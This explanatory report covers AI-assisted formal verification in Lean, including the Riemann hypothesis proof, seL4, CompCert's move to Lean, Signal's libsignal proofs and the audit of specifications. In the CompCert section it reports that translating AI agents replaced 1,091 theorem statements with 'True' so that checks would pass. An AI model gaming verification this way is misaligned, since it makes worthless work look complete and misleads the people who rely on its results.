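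In November, the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company's agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. Algebraic geometry had been one of the largest gaps in formalized mathematics, and UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* quotes the company's hope that others will build on the result. How useful it is to them will depend on whether thousands of definitions match the originals and work together. These figures come from the company and don't include the price or duration of the work, so they can't be used to calculate a speedup.

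The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a different kind of achievement, because there was no existing proof to translate. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all nontrivial zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. His main work on the problem ran from 6 October to 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and the Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

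The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, and the organization that develops Lean endorsed it. The statement, reprinted in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), describes the checks. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that specialists had reviewed, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, then accepted a copy of the proof that had been exported so that misleading code in the original files could not affect the check.

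Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Mereja says that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. One of these two checked the proof in just over three minutes.

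According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a log kept by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland showed one recheck of the full export with Lean's standard kernel still running on 22 November. The independent checkers in his log had already accepted the proof. On the same date, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Specialists have begun to extract a readable argument from the code, which *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes as too long for any person to check by hand.

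This proof has no sensible speedup factor, because mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. But it shows that AI can help find a new proof of a very hard theorem within weeks, and that others can then check it within about a day.

### What provable safety gains

The provable-safety program needs large libraries of formal mathematics. A proof about an aircraft or an insulin pump may rely on calculus, probability and linear algebra, and the people writing it can't prove all of these from the axioms each time. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the shared background of modern mathematics fills 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At RepoProver's price of about $100,000 a book, formalizing those textbooks would cost $100 million to $1 billion. The tenfold saving they consider possible would lower the cost to between $10 million and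 $100 million.

Cheap proof search also helps teams find faulty specifications early. If an attempt costs tens of dollars instead of taking weeks of an expert's time, a team can try proofs that may fail. Some failures will expose a faulty specification, much as Theo exposed the false lemma, and save whole rounds of the rework described in the last section.

The Riemann hypothesis proof also supports one of the program's central assumptions, that people can rely on a proof without understanding it. But the conditions were unusually good, because the statement was short and specialists had reviewed it before the proof existed. Problems can arise when agents also write the definitions, as happened with the Bender–Knuth involution, and a specification for an AI system would contain many new definitions.

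Most of the other successes also come from mathematics that was ready to formalize, with a clear text and much of its background already in a library. A safety team can't choose its subject for how easy it is to formalize. If its world model describes a physical system, it will probably need differential equations and numerical methods, where Meek and colleagues' agents finished fewer than half the proofs. If the model has to describe human users or an economy, there isn't yet a textbook of agreed definitions and theorems for the agents to translate.

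## Machine-written proofs that software is correct

AI systems run on ordinary software, so a guarantee about an AI system also depends on that software. Before AI tools could help, researchers had proved a few important programs correct and recorded the effort required. These records provide a firmer baseline for human effort than the mathematics projects do, because nobody had timed people working on the same text in those projects.

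### The human baseline

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof filled about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, 9 for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse and 11 for the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2, so some accounts give 20 person-years and others 22. The team expected a similar kernel to need only about 6 person-years of proof work.

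CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its first verified version had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq and took about three person-years over five calendar years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Press reports sometimes confuse person-years with calendar years. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert. The first figure should be in person-years, and the second is probably a person-year figure for a later, larger CompCert. Treating the seL4 figure as calendar time would make a four-week proof look 260 times faster, but the seL4 proof took less than twenty calendar years.

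The effort did make the software more secure. In its HACMS program, which began in 2012, the US defense research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified software on a pilotless helicopter. It then gave professional attackers control of a less critical part of the onboard computer. They could crash that part but couldn't break out of it to reach the flight controls. Few organizations could afford such protection, so verified software stayed rare.

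### What a software proof states

The basic statement about a program is a Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, then Q holds when C finishes. Here is a triple for a line of code that finds the midpoint between two whole numbers, rounding down:

```
{ lo ≤ hi }   mid := (lo + hi) / 2   { lo ≤ mid ≤ hi }
```

This is true in ordinary arithmetic but not on many computers. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so larger results wrap around to zero and count up again. If lo and hi are both 3 billion, their sum becomes about 1.7 billion, and the computed midpoint is about 850 million. Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years. A correct proof needs either an extra condition, that lo + hi stays below the limit, or different code, such as lo + (hi − lo) / 2.

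This kind of problem is rare in mathematics but common in programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that a proof about machine numbers may need bounds that have no effect on the mathematical answer. Loops are also difficult because a program may repeat them any number of times. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. Nested loops need an invariant for each level, and code that changes a list needs invariants about the whole list.

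For a large program, researchers usually prove refinement, which means that the program can do only what its specification allows. The specification may leave choices open. For example, it may let a scheduler run any program that is ready, while the code always picks the one with the highest priority. Klein and colleagues proved refinement in two steps, from an abstract specification to a more detailed one and from there to the C code. Because refinement carries through both steps, many properties they prove about the short abstract specification also hold for the code.

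CompCert's main theorem is also of this kind. If compilation succeeds, every observable behavior of the compiled program is one the original C program could have had. This guarantee no longer holds once the original program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

Proofs that software is correct usually need fewer new ideas than proofs of research theorems, but they need thousands of small steps that rely on one project's own definitions. They also go out of date, because a programmer who changes one function may break every proof that depends on it.

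### From single lemmas to whole programs

At the start of 2026, AI systems could prove about half of the individual lemmas in real verification projects. AutoReal, published in February, is a small language model that an organization can run on its own machines. Its developers trained it on explanations of why each step in existing proofs works, and they give it relevant definitions and lemmas from the project before each attempt. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4, compared with about 27% for earlier attempts, and 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

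Such a success rate does not mean that AutoReal could have done half the work of the seL4 proof, because people had already chosen every lemma and arranged them in an order that worked. The lemmas it failed to prove were also probably the ones that had taken experts longest.

*ProofCoder* (2026) compares several systems on another test, a set of 200 lemmas from a yearly competition for software-checking tools. An existing agent, AutoRocq, used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and proved 43% of the lemmas overall, with 73% of those about number overflow but only 28% of those about loop invariants. One configuration of ProofCoder used the same model and proved 55.5% overall and 48% of the loop-invariant lemmas, at an average cost of 52 cents a lemma. Organizing the same model's work better therefore helped most with loop invariants, where software proofs are hardest.

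Whole programs soon followed. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, used Claude to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. The AI wrote the program in Lean and proved a round-trip theorem about it:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This holds at every compression level for any data smaller than one gigabyte. But the round-trip theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the program makes files smaller, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it too. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply when an attacker sends the decompressor a file that no correct compressor could have produced.

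In June, Lean FRO (2026) reported that researchers had used Lean, with AI help, to verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the component that stops programs from misusing references to data. The verification took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

By November, one expert directing parallel AI agents had moved nearly all of CompCert's verified part from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original modules contain 149,038 lines, several times as many as CompCert's first version. Wang, Chen and colleagues couldn't translate the proofs line by line, because the two proof assistants differ in their logic, libraries and proof-building commands.

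The agents first tested the riskiest design choices on small examples. They then divided the code into 166 units, translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared the translations with the originals before the main proof work began. The first comparison found that translating agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which Lean can prove immediately. The project still compiled, and Lean's kernel would have accepted all of those worthless proofs. After eleven rounds of review, the agents proved all 4,908 recorded obligations.

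The expert intervened 1,071 times, but only three interventions gave technical direction. Most dealt with workflow and coordination. There is no formal proof that the Lean version matches the Rocq version, so Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested them against each other. The two versions produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 test programs compiled with optimization.

They then asked whether an agent could improve a verified compiler without breaking its proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours with the Lean version and 24 with the Rocq version. Programs compiled by its best Lean candidate ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled by the original CompCert, while the reduction for its best Rocq candidate was 2.3%. The agent finished 106 complete builds in Lean and 40 in Rocq. The comparison is weak evidence that Lean is the better system, because each version had only one attempt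 and some of the difference existed before the agent started. The experiment is much better evidence that agents can now change a large program and repair its proof within a day. If that holds more widely, keeping software verified as it changes may no longer require a permanent team of specialists.

### Signal's encryption, down to the processor's instructions

The largest result concerns Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. On 10 November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues) described how the team had used a system of AI agents from Google DeepMind to prove security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation.

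The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even when one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the encryption keys during their conversation. The team proved that together these provide forward secrecy, so someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, so the conversation becomes private again after the thief loses access. The team also proved authentication, which assures each person that they are talking to the right partner, and the secrecy of the handshake.

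Earlier projects mostly proved properties of a protocol's design or its source code. For example, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verified cryptography in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into a model in Lean, and the proof is about the model, so the user has to trust both Aeneas and the compiler. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoided this by starting from the binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. They compiled libsignal for AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, which most phones use.

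The agents first needed a mathematical model of the processor before they could prove anything about a binary. The model defines how each instruction changes the registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) and memory. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, wrap the result around at 2^64 and put it in a third. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents also modeled requests to the operating system and the behavior of Linux processes.

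Next, a human-guided agent wrote specifications of the code in Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to DeepMind's account in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then worked on the proofs without further guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

The proofs have two layers. About 1.2 million lines of Lean prove that the protocol, as specified, has the security properties, and another 5.3 million prove that the instructions in the binary carry out that protocol. Together, they show that the program itself has the properties, provided that the specifications and the processor model are correct. Those trusted parts total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's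 security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

When the proofs were complete, agents audited them and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean code, the reviewers had about 65,000 lines to read, which is a lot for a small team.

The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To check that the method could detect bugs, it put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also happen because the agents weren't good enough. Two bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate, and both were already known.

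#### Outside the scope

The proofs don't cover the Signal app as a whole. Tom's Hardware points out that an app could use libsignal correctly and still copy every message to someone else after decrypting it. The proofs also don't cover a different build of the library. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a small program-running engine down to its machine code, needed about 221,000 lines of Lean for one type of processor and 264,000 for another. A proof for a new processor may therefore be nearly as long as the first, although agents could reuse many of the first proof's ideas.

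The low-level cryptography is also partly outside the proof. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, these components enter the proof as contracts, meaning assumptions about what each one does. Cryptographic proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret even from a quantum computer, but its authentication still relies on the difficulty of a problem that a quantum computer could solve.

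### How much faster

ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying that the verification took four weeks and that such a task had historically taken expert teams years. If "years" means two to five, the verification was 26 to 65 times faster in calendar time. The table also includes the two other projects that allow a comparison.

| Project | Time with AI | Time without AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
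| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months, estimated | 4 to 5 |
| CompCert in Lean | About 6 weeks for one expert | 3 person-years for the first version | 26 |
| Signal's library | 4 weeks | 2 to 5 years, assumed | 26 to 65 |

The Move figure is the lowest. It is probably also the most reliable, because it compares the same job with and without AI, although the slower time is an estimate. The CompCert figure compares two different jobs. The original team had to invent the proof, while the agents had a complete proof to work from but had to reproduce a much larger version of it.

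The Signal figure is the least certain. No human team has done the same work, and libsignal differs from seL4 and CompCert in size and kind. If the paper's nine authors all worked full time for the four weeks, the project took about 0.7 person-years. The 6 to 20 person-years of seL4's proof work would be 9 to 29 times as much effort. But the four weeks may not include all the time spent building AlphaProof Code. If the whole project took six months, the calendar speedup would fall to between 4 and 10 times. Most of the effort also went into the specifications rather than the proofs.

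DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification had helped them, but nobody has estimated how much time it saved. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of the code that protects Signal's changing keys from quantum computers. Signal's engineers rerun those proofs automatically whenever they change the code. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) mentions Signal Shot, a public project begun in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the whole app in Lean.

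Lines of proof are a poor measure of the speedup. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 6.5 million lines would take 650 person-years, but a human team would never write that many. Agents' proofs tend to be repetitive, and proofs about machine code are long in any case. SafeJIT needed about 75 lines of Lean for each line of C, while seL4's proof, which in 2009 stopped at the C code, needed about 23. DeepMind's own counts also differ. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives only "over three million lines".

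Google declined to disclose the cost. RepoProver's textbook cost about 77 cents per line of Lean, and at that price the Signal proofs would have cost about $5 million. This estimate is very rough, because the two projects used different models and different kinds of proof. Twenty person-years of expert work at $100,000 a year would cost $2 million. The verification may therefore have been much faster than human work but no cheaper.

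In the earlier 20-year example, even the Move project's fourfold speedup would cut the 12 years of proof work to 3 years, if it applied to all of that work. A 65-fold speedup would cut it to about two months.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The first bugs in lean-zip turned up soon after its release, when the programmer Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent run it on more than 100 million malformed inputs. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found two bugs outside it. The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program asked for an enormous array, the runtime's calculation of its size wrapped around to a small number, much like the midpoint above. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. The second bug was in lean-zip's unverified parser for archive files. The parser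 used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny malicious file could make it request more memory than the computer had.

The round-trip theorem remained true throughout. It was about a mathematical function in Lean, while Gopinathan was attacking a program that a compiler had produced from that function and linked to a runtime written in another language.

Every verified program has a boundary like this. CompCert's theorem does not cover the software that reads the C file or the software that writes out and links the finished program, so those steps remain unverified. The Lean version of CompCert also relies on the Lean compiler, a C compiler, Lean's runtime and new code that passes data to the reused parts of the original. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended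 the proof to the compiled binary, so it no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. AlphaProof Code avoids relying on the compiler in the same way, but it relies instead on a model of the processor, and a mistake in that model could make the proof worthless.

Sometimes the proof itself depends on the compiler. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a large calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer without a kernel check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses it for a calculation that took about 478,000 processor-hours. The paper also gives a toy example of how the method can fail, in which the compiled code came from an older version of a definition and Lean accepted a proof of `False`, from which anything follows. A project can guard against this by listing the axioms behind its theorems, as Wang, Chen and colleagues did for more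 than 75,000 declarations in their compiler.

Hardware is harder to cover with a proof. A processor may have design faults, fail when it overheats, or leak information in ways that the proof's model of it omits. In 2018, researchers showed that many processors could reveal secret data through small differences in timing, even when every instruction gave the correct result. A proof about results alone can't rule out such an attack.

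Developers therefore still test verified software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write security software and four kinds of automatic check test it. Formal proof comes first because it covers all inputs. The second check compares the program's outputs with published correct answers, and the third connects the program to independent ones to see whether they can communicate. The fourth checks whether running time depends on secret data. The developers had to build it themselves because the standard tools didn't include one.

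## Deciding what is to be proved

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the theorem as written, but it can't check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it states the right requirement, and finding proofs faster doesn't shorten that work.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a program that sorts lists of numbers. The specification requires the output to be in ascending order:

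```
def Ordered (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
def SortSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop := ∀ xs, Ordered (f xs)
theorem empty_passes : SortSpec (fun _ => []) := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a list as ordered if no number is larger than one that comes after it. The second line defines a program f as meeting the specification if its output is ordered for every input list xs. The third line proves that a program that always returns the empty list `[]` meets the specification. The proof is correct because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

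The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and it is easy to get the repair wrong too. If every number in the output must appear in the input, the empty list still passes. If every number in the input must also appear in the output, the empty list fails, but a program could still turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The right condition is that each number appears equally often in both lists, which Lean calls a permutation:

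```
def SortSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Ordered (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

A specification can also require too much. If each number had to be strictly smaller than the next, no program could sort [2, 2]. The proof would fail, and the programmer would probably look for the reason. A specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, so the programmer gets no such warning.

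*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a real case much like this one. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

### An audit of translated textbooks

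Autoformalizing a textbook produces hundreds or thousands of statements, and any of them may differ from the book. Meek and colleagues audited three such translations: RepoProver's combinatorics textbook, M2F's analysis texts and their own numerical-analysis project. For each statement, a language model judged whether the Lean version implies the textbook version and vice versa.

If both answers are yes, the translation is faithful. If only the first is yes, the Lean version is stronger than the textbook theorem, which is acceptable because the textbook theorem follows from it. If the first answer is no, the Lean version diverges from the textbook theorem. Several Lean theorems can pass together if they cover every case of one textbook theorem.

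Meek and colleagues asked these questions in two ways. In the direct protocol, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the textbook statement, the prose around it and the Lean statement without its proof. In the round-trip protocol, DeepSeek translated the Lean statement back into English without access to the book. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then compared the translation with the textbook statement.

| Project | Statements judged directly | Divergent, direct | Divergent, round trip | Same verdict from both |
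|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% | 78% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% | 75% |
| Meek and colleagues | 95 | 42% | 40% | 73% |

RepoProver has its own reviewer agents, but the direct judge still found that almost one in five of its statements diverged from the book. In the numerical-analysis project, 55 of the book's 175 statements (31%) had a Lean version that the judge found acceptable.

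The two protocols agree closely on the totals but much less on which statements are wrong. If each had flagged RepoProver's statements at random, at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on about 70% of them; they actually agreed on 78%. The figures also imply that only about 8% of RepoProver's statements, 13% of M2F's and 27% of those in the numerical-analysis project were flagged by both protocols. The protocols are also not fully independent, since DeepSeek took part in both.

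Two of the researchers, who know Lean, then regraded 20 statements from their own project. The direct judge had passed 10 and marked 10 as divergent. The researchers agreed with all 10 passes and 8 of the divergences. In the other two cases, the judge had misinterpreted a convention. In one, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers, while the Lean definition takes the constant as an input and leaves the user to state that a suitable one exists. The judge wrongly treated this input as an extra assumption.

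If a fifth of the judge's flags are wrong, the true divergence rate in that project is about 34% rather than 42%. But ten cases are too few to establish the error rate precisely. A judge that misses faults in as many as a quarter of the statements it passes could also get ten passes right.

The confirmed divergences fell into three patterns:

- **Missing parts.** One textbook definition introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one of them.
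- **Added assumptions.** One Lean theorem requires a bound on the size of a matrix that the textbook theorem doesn't need. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, because it applies to fewer cases.
- **Restricted parameters.** One textbook theorem covers a certain kind of n × n matrix for every n. The agents proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7, which say nothing about larger matrices.

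The M2F result needs the most caution. For 1,834 of its 1,864 statements, the judge had M2F's own description of the theorem instead of the textbook's text. If the description was wrong and the code matched it, the audit would have counted the statement as faithful. The 25% therefore mostly measures how often M2F's code didn't match its own descriptions.

Meek and colleagues think their project diverged more than RepoProver's because Mathlib covered so little of its subject. That is plausible, but the two projects also used different systems and books. The audit left out some statements that its software couldn't read, and these tended to be the more complicated ones.

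### Mistakes in human specifications

Specifications written by people can be just as unreliable. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a Lean specification written by a person. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports an audit by AI agents that found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

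In 48 of the 80 cases, the author had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list is not empty, the program returns its largest element. Written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it. The remaining faults were errors of meaning, most often a misreading of the English description, which occurred in 21 specifications.

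Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification, especially when the error had weakened the specification. Proof search is therefore a less reliable way to find bad specifications than Theo's discovery of a false lemma might suggest.

### The slow step moves

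Proving programs correct used to be much harder for AI than writing their specifications. On *VERINA*, an earlier benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks but succeeded at only 4.9% of the proofs. By 2026, the best agent in Sosso and colleagues' tests wrote a program and proved it correct for 72 of the 78 CLEVER problems whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound. The two benchmarks contain different problems, but a difference in difficulty can't plausibly account for most of the improvement in proving.

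Infobae's report on DeepMind's Signal project describes a similar shift. Specialists used to spend a lot of time both describing the required properties and building the proof, and AI agents mainly shorten the proof work. Specifications now take a larger share of people's time because proofs take so much less, not because specifications have become harder to write.

Reviewing specifications can be a large job. The Signal project's specifications and processor model total 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, one expert would need six and a half working weeks to read them once. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that the team doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without oversight.

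Other projects have postponed the human review. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of AI-written Lean proofs for research on subjects such as auctions, voting and matching markets. By July 2026, the library held 986,391 lines and covered 20 papers fully and 4 partly. Reviewers don't need to read every line, because the system collects each paper's main definitions and theorems in one short file. A dashboard shows each statement from the paper beside its Lean version so that a person can check that they match. But people had used the dashboard only "sparsely", and Garg calls this check the key bottleneck.

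Part of the difficulty is finding reviewers who know both the subject and Lean. Garg was an author of 14 of the 20 completed papers, but he wrote none of the Lean code. He acknowledges that he can't easily tell whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, is the usual one. A reviewer may also have to check the definitions that the main statements rely on. One theorem, that a certain function is convex, is only useful if the library has defined convexity correctly.

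Review could also cost as much as the machine's work. At metered prices, the first 13 papers and about 5 unfinished ones would have cost about $16,400, or roughly $900 to $1,300 a paper. Two to three days of review by an expert earning $100,000 a year would cost about the same.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose suitable theorems themselves. Each agent was given a Python program and asked to write a Lean version with theorems and proofs. Every file from the coding agents Codex and Claude Code passed Lean's type checker, which allows unfinished proofs. But the two agents' theorems scored only about 0.10 out of 1 for how well they matched theorems people had written for the same programs.

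VeriBench is weaker evidence that specifications are now the main obstacle. Codex proved only 24% of the theorems it stated and Claude Code only 11%, so proving was also difficult within the one-hour limit. A Claude model assigned the matching scores, and in a separate check, a different model's scores correlated only moderately with ratings from five people. An agent could also lose points for stating sensible theorems that the human author hadn't chosen.

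### Using AI to check specifications

AI can help with specifications as well as proofs. Lahiri recommends testing a specification before anyone writes the program. The tester takes an input with its correct output and checks that the specification accepts the pair. The tester then changes the output in several ways and counts how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects.

For the sorting program, the input might be [3, 1, 2] and the correct output [1, 2, 3]. Four wrong outputs are [], [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. The first sorting specification rejects only the last of these, a score of 25%, so the programmer would know at once that something was missing. The permutation version rejects all four, but the faulty repair that lets a program drop duplicates does too, because this input has no repeated numbers. The test exposes that fault only if a person or model includes an input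 with repeated numbers, such as [2, 1, 2].

When researchers applied this method to specifications that people had already labeled, they found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications. They found the fault in the common-elements specification the same way.

Sosso and colleagues' agents used a more thorough method. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the human one. When the proof failed, the agent looked for the reason, often an input on which the two specifications disagreed. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed a similar search for disagreements between candidate specifications. The agents flagged 80 specifications in CLEVER, while an earlier test-based check had flagged only 18. The method can still miss an error that both specifications share. It also counts two specifications as equivalent if no program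 can satisfy either, which happened twice in the audit.

Generated tests can also replace some of the reading. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ and has the user pick the right output. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the user [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and have them accept or reject [2, 2] as the output. A user who rejects it has decided how to treat duplicates without reading any logic. In a trial Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The trial was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also can't reveal an error that all its candidate programs share.

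Back-translation helps people who can't read Lean, because they can compare two English statements instead. Garg's dashboard includes such a translation for each theorem. But back-translation may hide errors in the underlying definitions. A model translating a function named `JensenConvex` will probably write "convex" even if the library defines the term wrongly. Garg also warns that the same AI system wrote the Lean code and judged the translations, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

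Writing one specification for many tasks may save the most work. CompCert's theorem applies to every program the compiler translates. When an agent produced 106 builds of the Lean version in a day, none of them needed a new specification. On a smaller scale, programmers can state a class invariant, a condition that every operation on a data structure must preserve. Lahiri estimates that a well-chosen one can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. A mistake in a shared specification affects everything that relies on it, but people can examine one specification much more carefully than hundreds.

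### How much review remains

The CLEVER audit gives a rough measure of how much reading AI could save. Claude gave the main verdicts, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 also examined every problem. Between them, those two models flagged 77 of the 81 entries that Claude's audit had found faulty (counting one with a faulty helper definition) and 8 of the 80 it had judged sound. A person who read only the flagged entries would have read 85 of 161, slightly more than half, and missed 4 known faults. These figures leave out any fault that all three models overlooked.

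The saving should be larger when fewer specifications are faulty, because fewer would be flagged. But the share of faults the models miss matters more in a safety program than in a benchmark. The textbook audit gives less reason to trust the models to catch faults, because its two protocols often flagged different statements. A reviewer who read everything either protocol flagged would read about 29% of RepoProver's statements, compared with 18% for the direct protocol alone.

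AI can do much less when the original request has more than one reasonable meaning. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which removes every number that occurs more than once. Only the person who made the request knows which is right. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the agents' specifications differed from the human one, but all were defensible readings of the same description.

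Sosso and colleagues tried to get around this by asking Claude to list every reasonable reading. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and 15 of them matched the human version. Someone choosing among them would have to read almost three specifications per problem instead of one. Questions like TiCoder's would make the choice easier, but the person would still have to know what they wanted.

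## From verified software to guarantees about AI systems

DeepMind's agents could verify Signal's library because programmers had written it function by function and the processor's designer publishes what each instruction does. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the outputs look right. Its effects also depend on its surroundings, which have no published specification. A guarantee about an AI system therefore needs a proof about the network, an accurate model of its surroundings and a definition of harm that people accept.

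In a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute, Daggitt divided such a guarantee into proofs that different tools can handle. For a network that must keep a car in its lane, the first proof shows that the car stays in its lane if the steering always responds to the car's position within certain limits. The second connects positions in meters to the network's scaled inputs and outputs. The third shows that the network responds within those limits. An engineer could write the first proof in a proof assistant such as Lean. Daggitt considers the third infeasible in a proof assistant because networks are massive and have no parts with a meaning of their own. The proof therefore can't be split into a lemma for each function, as a proof about ordinary software can.

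### Bounding a network's output

Specialized tools called neural network verifiers produce the last proof. Many use bound propagation, which starts with a range of inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron can produce, layer by layer, through to the output.

A simple example is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second does the same with −x, computing max(0, −x). The output y is their sum. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

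The simplest method records only the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Both neurons stay between 0 and 1, so y stays between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two neurons can't both be large for the same x.

A better method keeps x in the bounds. On this range, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

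y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, and this short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The bound is exact because y equals 1 at both ends of the range.

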